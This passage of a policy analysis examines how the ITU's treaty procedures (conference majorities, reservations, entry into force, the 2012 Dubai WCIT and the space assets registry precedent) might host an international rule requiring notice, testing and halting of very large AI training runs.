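The protocol called for a supervisory authority that would appoint and dismiss the registrar, make the registry's rules and set its fees. The registrar, a separate body, would run the registry from day to day. According to a UNIDROIT presentation, the International Civil Aviation Organization, another UN agency, had agreed in principle to supervise the aircraft registry. That registry recorded its millionth entry in 2019. The ITU looked like a natural supervisor for the space assets registry because it already registers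 the frequencies and orbits that satellites use. An ITU observer expressed interest at the Berlin conference, which invited the organisation to consider the role.

When the ITU Council discussed the invitation in 2013, its members asked what the work would cost, how it related to the ITU's purposes and whether the ITU could set the fees freely. In 2014 they also raised the ITU's legal immunity and its relationship with the registrar. The secretariat had answers to most of these questions. User fees would cover the costs, the registrar would carry insurance and pay for its own errors, and an ITU member that stayed out of the protocol would owe nothing under it. By 2016 the Council recorded no objections of principle.

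The Council then endorsed conditions that went before the 2018 Plenipotentiary Conference in Dubai (ITU, 2018). The ITU's own treaties would prevail over the protocol in any conflict. The ITU could give up the role at any time if the role became incompatible with those treaties, and it would keep its immunity from national courts. Its term would be limited, perhaps to four years, and renewable only with its express agreement. UNIDROIT accepted the conditions but pointed out that the protocol might not be in force by 2022, when a four-year term would end.

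The members still declined to make the ITU the supervisor at the 2018 conference in Dubai, but they encouraged UNIDROIT to ask again at a later Plenipotentiary. Some states had supported the role, some wanted the ITU to keep watching developments, and others preferred a refusal, according to the minutes of UNIDROIT's Governing Council (UNIDROIT, 2019). UNIDROIT (2021) later told a UN committee that the ITU's secretariat had strongly supported the proposal, and that the commission preparing the registry had begun to consider other organisations.

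The Council's debates, which are the best evidence of why members hesitated, show that they worried about cost, liability and the connection with the ITU's purposes. The secretariat's assurances did not satisfy all of them. Refusing also had few consequences, because no state had yet joined the protocol, which needs ten parties and a working registry to enter into force. By April 2026 it had one party, Paraguay, which joined in November 2024, according to UNIDROIT's *Implementation and status of the Space Protocol* (2026).

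The space registry is a warning to governments planning an AI treaty. It was a modest job with its own income and a clear link to satellites, but the ITU's members declined it after seven years of discussion. An AI register would have a weaker link to the ITU's work, face much stronger opponents, and be harder to fund through fees. The aircraft registry spreads its costs over more than a million entries, while only a few developers train models above 10^26 operations, so either each notice would be expensive or governments would have to pay.

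The precedent is less discouraging about the law, because the Council treated supervision of another organisation's register as something the ITU could accept on conditions and did not require the ITU's members to join the treaty first. This would help with the sample rule, but the ITU could still take on only functions that its Constitution allows. Receiving notices and passing them on to the parties would be the easiest function to defend. A body created by the AI treaty itself would be a safer choice to decide whether a model had failed a test or a state had broken its duty to stop a developer.

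A safety rule is also at risk if its host can leave after four years. The Berlin conference allowed its preparatory commission to act as provisional supervisor and appoint another organisation if the ITU declined. An AI treaty would need a similar fallback, and its supporters would be wise to get the ITU's answer before naming it in the text.

### A framework convention with later protocols

States could start with a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and institutions and leaves the details to later protocols. They would then not have to agree on all three parts of the sample rule at once. For example, the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer mainly committed its parties to research and cooperation. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol limited chemicals that destroy ozone.

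In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas warn that a framework convention for AI can be ineffective, as many earlier framework conventions have been, if it contains only general promises. They prefer a hybrid with a wide scope that also sets specific duties and mechanisms from the start on issues where states already agree. They argue that this kind of framework convention may be the most workable option for governing AI internationally.

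For the sample rule, the hybrid would put the duty to notify in the convention itself. States would probably find this part easiest to accept, because the European Union already requires a similar notice and the United States briefly did under President Biden's order. A first protocol could add testing and the exchange of results once states had some experience with the notices and trusted one another's testers. A second protocol could add the duty to stop. The compute threshold could go in an annex with a quicker amendment procedure, so that states could raise it without renegotiating the convention.

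This sequence would also make it easier to involve the ITU. States could ask it to handle only the notices at first and choose a different body for testing. Handling notices is close to the supervisory role the ITU considered for space assets. If the 2030 Plenipotentiary Conference refused, a provisional secretariat could keep the register running.

States might join the convention and ignore the protocols. The United States ratified the 1992 framework convention on climate change but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on the emissions of developed countries. The same could happen with an AI convention, and states with frontier developers would be most likely to reject the protocol containing the duty to stop. The world would then have a register of very large training runs but no agreed way to halt a dangerous one. Supporters could reduce this risk by putting a narrow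 duty to stop in the convention from the start, perhaps limited to models that give substantial help with biological weapons. But they would then have to win the argument over that duty in the first negotiation, and the framework model was meant to postpone that argument.

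## Adoption, reservations and entry into force

To put an AI rule in one of the ITU's own treaties, a conference would first have to adopt the text by a majority. Each state would then decide whether to be bound by it.

### From proposal to signature

A government has to start early, as the deadlines for the 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha show. According to ITU's *Virtual training on preparation of proposals for PP-26* (2026), treaty amendments were due on 9 March and other proposals, such as drafts of new resolutions, on 9 July. The firm deadline for all contributions was 19 October, so that the secretariat could translate them.

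Even after the March deadline, Article 55 of the ITU Constitution lets any state propose changes to an amendment, including during the conference. A government could therefore file a short amendment on time, adding AI regulations to the list in Article 4, and negotiate the wording at the conference. Opponents could also propose changes to weaken it.

Governments usually settle their positions in regional groups first, and each group's members then submit joint texts known as common proposals. Before the Doha conference, every region held preparatory meetings, and the ITU planned four more where the regions could compare positions, the first on 13 January 2026 (ITU, *Introduction to PP-26*, 2025). The Arab group held its second meeting in Riyadh in August 2025 (MEA Tech Watch, *Qatar Enhances Regional Cooperation Ahead of Hosting ITU Plenipotentiary 2026*, 2025). Two months before the conference,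 governments, companies and civil society groups adopted non-binding opinions at an ITU policy forum in Nassau to help build consensus, according to IT-Online (2026). A government that wanted a whole region behind its AI proposal at the 2030 conference would need a draft by about mid-2029.

Under ITU's *General Rules of Conferences, Assemblies and Meetings of the Union*, a proposal needs the support of at least one other delegation before the conference can discuss it. The plenary, the meeting of all delegations, then assigns it to a committee. The plan for Doha had Committee 5 examine amendments to the founding treaties, Committee 6 handle finance and management, and a working group take up public policy, including the Internet. The sample rule might have passed through all three. The draft timetable gave Committee 5 fewer than 20 hours of meetings over three weeks for all its business.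 Working groups can meet at other times, but sponsors who arrived without broad agreement would be short of time.

Once a committee approves a text, an editorial committee tidies the wording and aligns the six language versions. The plenary reads the text twice, on blue paper and then on pink, and it becomes final at the second reading. The conference puts all its decisions into the Final Acts, which delegates were due to sign in Doha on the last afternoon, 27 November. Signing does not make an amendment binding on a state, which must still ratify it or consent in some other way.

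### Counting the votes

The Constitution suspends a Member State's single vote when its arrears equal or exceed the contributions it owed for the two preceding years. This can be a small sum, because states choose how many units to pay. The ITU Council has provisionally kept the unit at 318,000 Swiss francs a year for 2028 to 2031, so a least developed country that pays the minimum, a sixteenth of a unit, would lose its vote with arrears of about 40,000 francs.

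A delegation also needs credentials. For a Plenipotentiary, the head of state, head of government or foreign minister must sign them, under Article 31 of ITU's *Convention*. A state that cannot attend may ask another delegation to vote and sign for it, but no delegation can cast more than one proxy vote.

The majority required depends on which treaty the conference is changing. An amendment to the Constitution needs the approval of at least two-thirds of the accredited delegations with the right to vote, while an amendment to the Convention needs more than half of them. Neither treaty sets a special majority for revising the Administrative Regulations, so the General Rules apply, and a revision passes if more than half of the delegations voting for or against it vote in favor. In every case, more than half of the accredited delegations with the right to vote must be present or represented.

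If all 179 states that IT-Online counted in Doha had been accredited and entitled to vote, the quorum would have been 90 and the majorities would have been as follows. The last row assumes the same attendance at a conference on the Regulations.

| Change | Majority | Votes needed out of 179 | Effect of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the Constitution | Two-thirds of accredited delegations with a vote | 120 | Same as voting no |
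| Amend the Convention | More than half of accredited delegations with a vote | 90 | Same as voting no |
| Revise the Administrative Regulations | More than half of those voting for or against | 90 if all vote; 70 if 40 abstain | None |

These figures may be slightly too high, because delegations cast only 173 votes when they re-elected the Secretary-General, as Business News This Week reported. With 173 voters, the first two thresholds would be 116 and 87.

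Opponents of a constitutional amendment therefore have a large advantage. They can block it if 60 of 179 delegations don't vote yes, even if some of those delegations only abstain or leave the room. Revising the Regulations is much easier. With only 90 delegations present and 45 of them abstaining, 23 votes would be a majority. If abstentions exceed half of all votes cast, the conference must postpone the matter to a later meeting, where abstentions no longer count. A revision passed with 23 votes would have little authority, but it would be valid.

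Several procedural rules would matter for AI in particular. The conference must settle any question of competence before it votes on the substance, so opponents could make it decide first whether the training of models is within its powers. Even if the sponsors won that vote, the International Court of Justice has warned that a majority can exceed an organisation's powers. The meeting can also divide a proposal and vote on each part, so opponents could defeat the duty to stop separately. Any five delegations can obtain a secret ballot, which might help the sponsors, because a government that depends on American or Chinese technology could support the rule without either country knowing.

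### Why conferences prefer consensus

Delegations seldom rely on these majorities to adopt treaties. They reached the Doha outcomes by consensus, and the General Rules provide for a decision on each proposal "if necessary by a vote". Under Article 32B of the Convention, a delegation in the minority should also go along with the majority as far as it can.

ITU members avoid votes mainly because the organisation relies on governments to apply its rules at home. A plan for sharing radio frequencies is of little use if a large neighbour ignores it. Outvoting that neighbour does not change its conduct, and may give it a reason to refuse the whole package. The 2012 conference on the International Telecommunication Regulations ended in a vote, and the members are still divided over the result. Governments also know that they will be in the minority on other subjects and will want the same consideration.

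Consensus in this setting means that no delegation formally objects, even if some dislike the text. The chair does much of the work of reaching consensus. The host government normally nominates the conference chair, and in Doha the chair was Ahmad bin Abdulla AlMuslemani, president of Qatar's communications regulator. India will host the 2030 conference, according to TelecomTalk's *ITU Members Confirm India as Host of the 2030 Plenipotentiary Conference* (2026), so an Indian official would probably preside over any attempt there to amend the Constitution for AI.

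The chair can propose postponing or closing a debate, and can offer proposals to speed it up. A chair who wants to avoid a vote typically sends the disputed paragraph to a small group that includes its strongest critics, talks to delegations in private, then returns with a compromise. When nobody seems likely to object, the chair announces that the text will stand unless a delegation asks to speak.

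Delegations tell the chair in writing which changes they will resist. In an ITU proposal, a state can mark a provision "NOC", for no change, and underline the letters to make a very strong request that the text stay as it is. If the United States put an underlined NOC beside the list of purposes in Article 1, the chair would know before the conference opened that widening the ITU's mandate would be among the hardest points to settle.

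### Reservations and declarations

A state can let a text pass by consensus and still refuse part of it by making a reservation, a formal statement that it will not be bound by a provision or will be bound only on conditions. Reservations make consensus easier to reach, but parties may then have different obligations under the same text.

Article 32B sets out two procedures for reservations. For the Administrative Regulations, a delegation makes its reservation at the end of the conference, and can also make one for an absent state that gave it a proxy. For amendments to the Constitution or the Convention, a state can declare at signature that it keeps the right to make reservations, and then has until it ratifies to decide what they are. The second procedure suits a government that wants its parliament or its AI companies to study the text first. In both cases, a reservation made after the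 conference is valid only if the state confirms it when it consents to be bound.

States confirmed their statements in this way before the present wording existed. According to the United Nations Treaty Series, Canada ratified the 1992 Constitution and Convention in June 1993 and confirmed the declarations it had made at signature, and Mexico did the same with its reservations that September.

Many of the statements attached to ITU Final Acts are broader than a reservation to one article. In the most common formula, a government reserves the right to take any measures it considers necessary to protect its interests if other members fail to comply with the treaties, or if their reservations harm its telecommunication services. Dozens of states file some version of it at each conference. A state that files it warns other members that it may respond to their conduct, which in many cases it could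 do anyway, but gains no exemption from any particular obligation.

Other declarations continue political disputes. At several radio conferences, Cuba has protested against American broadcasts to the island, and the United States has replied with a declaration asserting its right to broadcast there free of jamming. The statements did not settle the dispute, but they allowed each government to sign the same document without appearing to accept the other's position.

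A reservation to the sample rule could be very damaging. A state with leading developers might accept the register and the tests but reserve its position on the duty to stop. It would then be a party in good standing, with access to other states' notices and test results, while its companies could keep training a model that had failed. The general law of treaties does not allow reservations that defeat the purpose of the rule, and other governments could object on that ground. But no court would automatically decide the point, and those governments might prefer to have the state as a partial member than not at all.

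### When a state becomes bound

An amendment to the Constitution takes effect on a date that the conference fixes, but only between the states that have ratified it by then, and a state's silence does not count as consent. All the amendments from one conference form a single instrument, so a state cannot ratify only some of them. For example, if the 2030 conference adopted both an AI amendment and new election rules, a government that wanted the election rules would have to accept the AI amendment too or make a reservation against it.

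Ratification can be slow. Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (2017), was still publishing amendments from the 1998 Plenipotentiary in its treaty series 19 years later, although publication may lag behind ratification. Members have also looked for ways to amend the Constitution less often. In 2010 they set up a working group on a "stable" Constitution, whose final report appears in ITU's *Report by the Chairman of the Council Working Group* (2013). An amendment on AI would conflict with that aim, particularly if states expected to revise it as the technology changed.

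The Administrative Regulations have a faster procedure. For states that have notified their consent, a revision enters into force on the date set in its text. Under Article 54, a state that signed the revision but has not notified a decision must apply it provisionally until it does, unless it opposed this when it signed. If it notifies no decision within 36 months of the entry into force, the ITU treats it as having consented, subject to any reservation it made when it signed.

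Suppose a conference in 2028 adopted new ITRs with rules on AI in international networks, to take effect on 1 January 2030. A state that signed without objecting would have to apply the rules from that day. If it sent no decision on whether to be bound, it would be fully bound from 1 January 2033, perhaps without a vote in its parliament.

The article links the 36 months to provisional application, which depends on signature. On the most natural reading, a state that never signed does not become bound by staying silent. It is less clear whether silence binds a state that signed but opposed provisional application. A cautious government would avoid the risk by sending the Secretary-General a written refusal.

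Treating silence as consent can therefore help a rule spread among governments with no strong view of it, which is useful for administrative duties such as filing notices. It will not bind a government determined to stay out. Any state with a large AI industry would have lawyers watching the deadline. It would probably oppose provisional application too, since a company could otherwise have to abandon a costly training run under a rule that its country's legislature had not approved.

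### Adopting the rule without the leading AI states

Suppose supporters put the whole sample rule to a vote and the conference decides that it has the necessary powers. Of 179 delegations, 100 vote for the rule, 40 vote against, and 39 abstain. The rule passes as a revision of the Regulations, with 100 of the 140 votes that count, but falls 20 votes short as an amendment to the Constitution.

Which states voted against the rule would matter more than how many did. The companies behind the strongest current models are nearly all American or Chinese. If the United States and China voted against the rule and the other 177 delegations voted for it, it would pass with 99 per cent support under any of the three majorities. But it would not bind either of the two governments with authority over those companies unless that government later consented, so the register would initially receive very few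 notices.

Such a rule might have a small effect, because American companies also rent or build data centres abroad, and a participating state could apply the rule to training runs on its territory. Those companies could respond by training in the United States instead. The rule would also apply to new developers in participating states as they reached the threshold, so those states would restrict companies that were trying to catch up while the leading companies remained free. Their governments might well refuse to ratify the rule, even after voting for it.

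Some treaties protect the first states to join from being bound alone by delaying entry into force until particular states have joined. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, and it is still not in force because several have not ratified. An AI treaty could name the states with frontier developers in the same way, but this would let each of them block its entry into force. The ITU's own amendment procedure is poorly suited to this approach, because a conference sets the date on which amendments take effect, and they then bind the states that have ratified them. A separate treaty would give the drafters more freedom.

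### What a consensus text might look like

If supporters needed the United States and China to take part and sign, they would probably have to give up much of the rule's force. The ITU's existing treaties contain plenty of suitably weak wording. Under Article 44 of the Constitution, states "shall endeavour" to limit the frequencies they use, which, like Hill's transparency clause, requires only an attempt. Article 34 reserves each state's right to cut off private communications that appear dangerous to its security, in accordance with its national law. An AI compromise modelled on Article 34 would turn the duty to stop a model into a right to stop it, which governments already have.

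Each part of the sample rule could weaken. The duty to notify might survive, but with an exception for commercially confidential information and with notice due after training instead of before. Governments might promise only to encourage testing and to share results where their law permits. The third part might become a promise to take all practicable steps against serious risks, with each state judging what is practicable. A state could then comply with the whole text while a company on its territory released a model that had failed a listed test.

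The weaker text is probably worth having for notices. Other governments would learn more from a late and incomplete notice from Washington or Beijing than from a punctual one from a country where nobody trains a frontier model, and states could tighten the form later. For the duty to stop, a consensus text of this kind would add almost nothing to national law, and it could do harm if governments cited it as proof that they had dealt with the problem. Supporters would do better to leave that duty out, say so, and keep it for a later protocol.

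### Whether to forbid reservations

Drafters could try to prevent the most damaging exemptions by forbidding all reservations, as the Montreal Protocol and the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change do.

A ban on reservations would face a legal obstacle within the ITU's treaties. Article 32B of the Convention gives states the right to make reservations to the Regulations, and the Convention ranks above them, so it would override a ban written into the ITRs. Supporters could amend Article 32B or put the ban in the Constitution, but states could use their existing right to make reservations against that amendment until they ratified it. A separate AI treaty would avoid the difficulty because its parties could set their own terms from the start.

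Even in a separate treaty, the clause barring reservations would help only against governments that want to join on easier terms. It would stop a state from enjoying the benefits of the register while exempting its companies from the duty to stop. A government that rejects that duty outright would stay out, and an undecided one would bargain harder over the text because it could not enter a reservation later. A state could also still issue an interpretive declaration announcing a very narrow understanding of what counts as failing a test.

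A limited ban on reservations seems more useful than a complete one. The treaty could forbid reservations to the duty to notify, on which the rest of the rule depends, but let states opt out of the duty to stop through an express declaration that they must renew every few years. Other governments would then know which developers were exempt from the duty to stop, and the state would have to defend the exemption at each renewal.

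## The 2012 Dubai conference and the dispute since

The ITU last tried to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs) at a World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT), which met in Dubai from 3 to 14 December 2012. Governments adopted a new text, but only 89 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign it did so. The United States, Japan and every European Union delegation were among the 55 that refused or held back. Anyone proposing a binding AI rule in the ITU will have to explain why many governments would not decline to sign it too.

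### Why states reopened the 1988 treaty

Governments adopted the earlier ITRs in Melbourne in 1988, when most countries had a single telephone company, usually owned by the state. When someone in France called Senegal, the French company charged the caller and paid the Senegalese company a share, based on a price per minute known as the accounting rate. Poorer countries received more calls than they made, so these payments brought them foreign currency. Much of the treaty dealt with how companies should keep and settle these accounts.

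Article 9 also allowed special arrangements outside the ordinary rules. Richard Hill, the Sector Member who drafted the AI clauses for the ITRs, argues that this article removed restrictions that could have slowed the spread of the Internet. His statement is annexed to ITU's *Report of the Sixth Meeting of the Expert Group* (2026), which also quotes Canada's opposing view that the worldwide success of telecommunications "has not been the result of the ITRs".

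By the 2000s, competition between private companies and cheap Internet calls had taken much of the traffic out of the accounting-rate system. Many developing countries lost income as a result. Governments also had complaints that the Melbourne text did not address, such as spam and the price of using a mobile phone abroad. They disagreed about whether a treaty was the right remedy. According to Hill, the United States argued from 1998 to 2010 that the ITRs had served the industry well and needed no changes. The 2006 Plenipotentiary Conference nevertheless decided to hold a WCIT in 2012.

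### The proposals and the campaign against them

Russia made the most ambitious proposal on Internet naming. It wanted the treaty to give all states equal rights to manage the Internet, including the assignment of names and addresses. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, coordinated the naming system under a contract with the US government, an arrangement that many other governments resented. During the conference, Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and several other states prepared a joint draft with similar language. The draft leaked, and its sponsors withdrew it within days.

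The argument over traffic charges began with ETNO, an association of European telephone companies. It wanted the treaty to support payment by the network that sends traffic, as in the old telephone system. A video company in California might then have to pay a network in Cameroon to deliver a film to a viewer there. Some African and Arab governments liked the idea because their networks carried growing amounts of foreign data and earned little from it. Opponents replied that content companies might stop serving countries where delivery cost more than the audience was worth.

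Other proposals would have required states to cooperate on network security and act against spam. Supporters saw these as ordinary duties between states, since an attack or a flood of spam in one country can easily affect another. Critics feared that governments would use a security clause to justify surveillance. They also pointed out that a government can hardly identify spam without examining some of what people send.

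The ITU made the suspicion worse by keeping most proposals behind a password. Two researchers at George Mason University's Mercatus Center set up the website WCITLeaks to publish documents that delegates sent them. Google ran a petition for a "free and open" Internet, and trade unions and civil liberties groups also campaigned. During the conference, the US House of Representatives voted 397 to 0 for a resolution against government control of the Internet. The American delegation therefore had very little room to compromise, even on mild wording.

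### How the conference came to a vote

Hamadoun Touré, then the ITU's secretary-general, had said before the conference that it would work by consensus. In the early hours of 13 December, the delegations did not agree on a draft resolution on the Internet. The chair, Mohamed Nasser Al Ghanim of the Emirati telecommunications regulator, asked them to raise their nameplates so that he could judge the sense of the room. He found that a majority supported the resolution and treated it as adopted. When Spain asked whether this had been a vote, he said it had not.

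The resolution was not binding. It asked the secretary-general to help the ITU play an active part in developing the Internet, and it repeated a line about the equal role of all governments that the United States had accepted at a 2005 UN summit. But opponents had come to Dubai to keep the Internet out of the conference's outcome, and they lost on that point through a procedure that the chair said was not a vote.

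A second dispute came to a vote that evening. African states wanted the preamble to recognise the right of Member States to access international telecommunication services. Some governments under American sanctions had complained that they could not get such services. Western delegations objected to a right that belonged to states rather than people, especially next to a new sentence on human rights. Iran asked for the vote, and the proposal passed by 77 to 33, with eight abstentions.

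The preamble sentence won 70 per cent of the votes for and against, far above the majority needed to revise the Regulations. The United States then announced that it could not sign, and Britain, Canada and others also declined. The vote may have mattered less than its timing suggests. The head of the American delegation, Terry Kramer, also objected to the clauses on security and spam, the range of companies the treaty covered, and the Internet resolution, so removing the preamble sentence would probably not have satisfied him.

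Democracies and authoritarian states were on both sides of the split at the signing ceremony on 14 December. Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and South Africa signed with Russia and China, while India, Kenya and Belarus did not sign. Some governments that did not sign said they needed to consult at home, so not all 55 non-signatories necessarily opposed the text.

### What the new treaty changed

The adopted text was much milder than the proposals that had alarmed its critics. It was also less useful than its supporters had hoped.

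| Subject | What critics feared | What supporters hoped for | What the 2012 ITRs provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet naming | Government control of names and addresses | An equal say for all governments | No rule on naming |
| Traffic charges | Fees on websites that send data abroad | More income for local networks | Commercial agreements, or accounting rates under national rules |
| Security | A legal excuse for surveillance and censorship | A duty to protect networks together | States must endeavour to ensure that networks are secure and robust |
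| Spam | Inspection of private messages | Joint action against bulk messages | States should endeavour to take measures against it |
| Roaming prices | Interference in the market | Lower bills for travellers | Clearer information on prices, with no cap |

The word "Internet" does not appear in the treaty's articles. One clause refers to Internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, as "telecommunication traffic exchange points". Article 1 excludes the content of communications from the treaty.

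Critics replied that a spam clause would in practice extend the treaty to content, even though Article 1 excluded it. This was a reasonable concern about how governments might cite the treaty, but the text gave them no new powers. A government could already censor messages under its own law. The claim that the treaty would hand the Internet to the United Nations was wrong about the adopted text, though much closer to the truth about Russia's proposal.

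Supporters of the ITRs had reason to be disappointed as well. Hill thinks the regulations still matter, but in his statement annexed to the expert group's final report, which the ITU published in March 2026, he proposes replacing the security article with 19 more specific commitments. One would require states not to put hidden access points, or "backdoors", into mass-market products, and another would limit the spread of cyber weapons. He also asks for a new article on spam and finds the provision on taxing international services difficult to understand.

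The 19 commitments would help with some AI incidents. Under one of them, states would not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts carried out through information technology. This might apply if a government knew that AI agents on its territory were attacking a foreign hospital on another state's behalf and did nothing. But a conference that covered cyber weapons as well as AI would raise even more points of disagreement than the Dubai conference did.

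### One treaty in two versions

The 2012 ITRs took effect on 1 January 2015, but states that stayed out remained bound by the 1988 version, agreed in Melbourne. Under ITU rules, signatories that did not notify the ITU of a decision within 36 months could become fully bound by the 2012 version on 1 January 2018.

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties determines which version applies. Under Article 40, an amendment does not bind a state that has not accepted it. Article 30 sets the rule for each pair of states. If one is a party to both versions and the other only to the earlier one, the earlier version governs their relations. If both have accepted the new version, that version governs.

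For example, Brazil and South Korea both signed the 2012 text, so it applies between them once both are bound. The 1988 text still applies between Brazil and the United States, and between the United States and Japan. A Brazilian telephone company could therefore deal with its Korean and American partners under different treaties. It would seldom notice the difference, because its contracts with both companies set the prices and technical terms.

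The final report records a disagreement about whether having two versions of the ITRs is a problem. Some members saw no practical difficulty, since the Vienna Convention determines which one applies. Others wanted a single version for all states, as with the Radio Regulations, and thought that having two made the ITRs less useful and harmed the ITU's image. The first group has the stronger argument on telephone services, where companies can fill gaps by contract.

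An AI rule would be much harder to apply between some pairs of states and not others. Governments could share test results and notices of training runs only with states that had accepted the same duty. But a government that stops a training run stops it for every state. If the state where the developer trains has not accepted the duty to stop, the model may be released and used everywhere, including in states that have accepted it.

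Another WCIT could also produce a third version of the regulations, with some states accepting rules on AI in international networks and others staying with the 2012 or 1988 text. Lawyers could still work out which version applied between any two governments, but most of the benefit of a common rule would be lost.

### Three expert groups and no agreement

A resolution of the Dubai conference, quoted in ITU's *Periodic review of the International Telecommunication Regulations* (2022), described the ITRs as "high-level guiding principles" that should not need frequent amendment but might need periodic review. In 2016 the ITU Council set up an expert group to review them. The group met four times in 2017 and 2018, chaired by Fernando Borjón of Mexico. A second group, chaired by Lwando Bbuku of Zambia, met six times between 2019 and 2022, and a third, chaired by Shahira Selim of Egypt, met six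 times from 2023 to 2026.

The third group had to consider new trends, evidence about how companies and governments use the treaty, and whether high-level principles were still relevant. Its members could not even agree whether these tasks allowed them to go through the treaty clause by clause. At the last meeting, in January 2026, some members objected that four of the six papers on the agenda fell wholly or partly outside the group's remit. One of the four was the paper in which Hill linked his AI clauses to the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

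Supporters of that paper argued that networks increasingly use AI to route and manage traffic, with effects across borders, so the ITRs were a suitable place to discuss it. Opponents answered that the group's job was to review the ITRs and that the Global Call does not mention them. This objection was narrow but hard to dismiss, and it shows that members could spend a lot of time debating whether they may discuss an AI proposal before they reach its contents.

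The group had somewhat better evidence on whether operators still use the treaty. A survey of companies in Europe found no examples of use. Another survey, in the region of the Russian-led Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications (RCC), found that operators cite the ITRs in some contracts and apply them indirectly in others. Some agreements between governments in that region also refer to the ITRs. The final report gives no sample size for either survey, and governments with a known position on revision supplied both results.

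Both findings could still be correct, because telecommunications markets differ. European companies rely on commercial contracts and EU law, while companies elsewhere may follow older practices. Hill makes a third argument, that companies depend on the ITRs even without citing them, because the treaty's provisions on special arrangements free companies from the accounting-rate system. That is plausible as legal history, but it does not show that a company would now change its prices or routes if the treaty disappeared.

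The United States took a very different position in March 2008, according to Hill's statement. It rejected the claim that the treaty was outdated and told the ITU that American carriers regularly cited it in contracts with foreign companies. It also warned that removing the ITRs could disrupt services. The United States was then citing companies' use of the treaty as a reason to leave it alone, whereas opponents of revision now cite evidence that companies do not use it.

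Some members gave about 20 subjects as reasons to revise the ITRs, including AI, satellite constellations, 5G, taxes, privacy and falling income from voice calls. This is weak support for an AI treaty, since a government could favour revision because of lost telephone revenue and have no firm view on AI. Besides the objection that treaties are too inflexible, some members argued that even if governments wanted treaty rules on new technology, those rules would not have to go in the ITRs. That argument leaves more room for a separate AI treaty than for an AI chapter in the ITRs.

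The group ended with four options, each of which had some support:

- suspend discussions because members do not agree on how to proceed;
- suspend them until members do agree;
- set up another expert group; or
- hold a WCIT to revise, streamline or abolish the ITRs.

The expert group reached no consensus on any of the options. RCC's *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026) calls them recommendations, but in the ITU document they are only suggestions from some members. The RCC account also leaves out the first option, which is the least favourable to the RCC.

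### What the main governments wanted

The United States supported the draft report at the January meeting. It also asked the secretariat to estimate what the group had cost since 2023, so that the Doha conference could consider this when deciding the group's future. Some members replied that the money was a matter for the Council or the Plenipotentiary. The request would have helped anyone who wanted to propose ending the review, though it was not itself such a proposal.

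Eight European states, including Germany and the United Kingdom, called the draft balanced and wanted it sent to the Council as a factual record. They stressed that members had no consensus on the treaty's role, relevance or future. They had little to lose from this position, because without a new conference they could continue under the 1988 text.

The RCC asked for a WCIT that could revise all or part of the ITRs. It argued that some parties' lack of interest should not prevent the others from improving the rules. In its view, richer countries were writing technology treaties in closed regional groups while keeping the ITRs at their 1988 level, and developing countries without such groups had no other place to negotiate. It did not name the closed treaties. The complaint does not fit the Council of Europe's AI treaty very well, since states outside Europe helped negotiate it and can join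 it.

The RCC also accepted that states content with the 1988 version could keep it. This is workable for telephone accounts, but for the sample rule it would mean a treaty without the United States and probably without the developers that the rule most needs to cover. Support for revision extends beyond the RCC. Ghana had submitted a paper in favour of it, and China one on new trends that might affect the treaty.

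### What Doha decided on the ITRs

The question went to the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha in November 2026, where delegations had to decide the future of Resolution 146, under which the expert groups had worked. Some proposals would have reopened treaty negotiations, and others would have ended the review. The Internet Society opposed a new WCIT, warning that it could revive the "divisive 2012 split outcome". A group of African countries filed an amendment to the resolution on 7 November, two days before the opening and well after the general deadline, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. The amendment concerned how the ITU reviews the ITRs and would not itself have changed the treaty.

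The outcome on the ITRs is not public. The ITU's closing announcement does not explain how delegates resolved the competing proposals, and only authorised users can read the provisional Final Acts, as CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported on 28 November. It is therefore unclear whether Doha called a new WCIT or rejected one. A decision to reopen the treaty would probably have attracted attention, so Doha may not have made one, but this cannot be confirmed until the ITU publishes the text.

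The timetable for AI rules depends on that text. If the Doha Plenipotentiary approved a WCIT for 2028, a government would have less than two years to build support for even the narrow rule on AI in networks. If it set up a fourth expert group on the usual four-year cycle, the group would report to the 2030 Plenipotentiary, and a conference could only follow that. If it ended the review, supporters could still ask a later Plenipotentiary for a WCIT, but they would have to start the argument again.

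### Does Dubai rule out a general treaty?

The ITU can still formally adopt a general treaty. It did so in 2012, and the text is in force among the states that accepted it. Nearly every member accepted the general treaty from the 1988 conference. The 2012 treaty did not win such wide acceptance, but an unusually bitter campaign surrounded that conference, and one failure is too little evidence to conclude that the ITU can never again adopt a treaty that nearly all members accept.

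The dispute in Dubai did not ruin the ITU's other conferences. Internet Society's *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference Is Coming To a Close* described the dialogue at the 2014 Plenipotentiary in Busan as much more positive than in 2012 and more focused on consensus. In Doha, 158 of the 179 states present (88 per cent) signed the Final Acts, compared with 62 per cent of those entitled to sign in Dubai. These figures are only roughly comparable, since a delegation may leave a signing ceremony for reasons unrelated to the text, but the gap is large.

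Still, the precedent has become worse since the 2012 conference. Three expert groups have held 16 meetings, and members do not yet agree on whether to revise the ITRs. Many governments in Dubai rejected the text even though its wording was mild, mostly asking them to "endeavour" to do things. They distrusted how others would use it, and refusing it had almost no consequences for them.

The same two conditions could easily apply to AI. A government with leading developers might suspect that rivals would use the sample rule to slow its companies or obtain their secrets. It could also stay out and keep its chips, researchers and customers. The Dubai conference supports the claim that the ITU will have great difficulty making a general treaty that matters when powerful members distrust the treaty's purpose and lose nothing by refusing. Better drafting and an earlier start could reduce the distrust,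 but they would not give those members more to lose by refusing.

### Why the Radio Regulations held together

The same governments have kept revising the Radio Regulations at World Radiocommunication Conferences in 2015, 2019 and 2023, the last also in Dubai. The United States, Japan and the United Kingdom signed the results, alongside Russia and China. The dispute therefore cannot be explained by a general distrust of the ITU as a place to make treaties.

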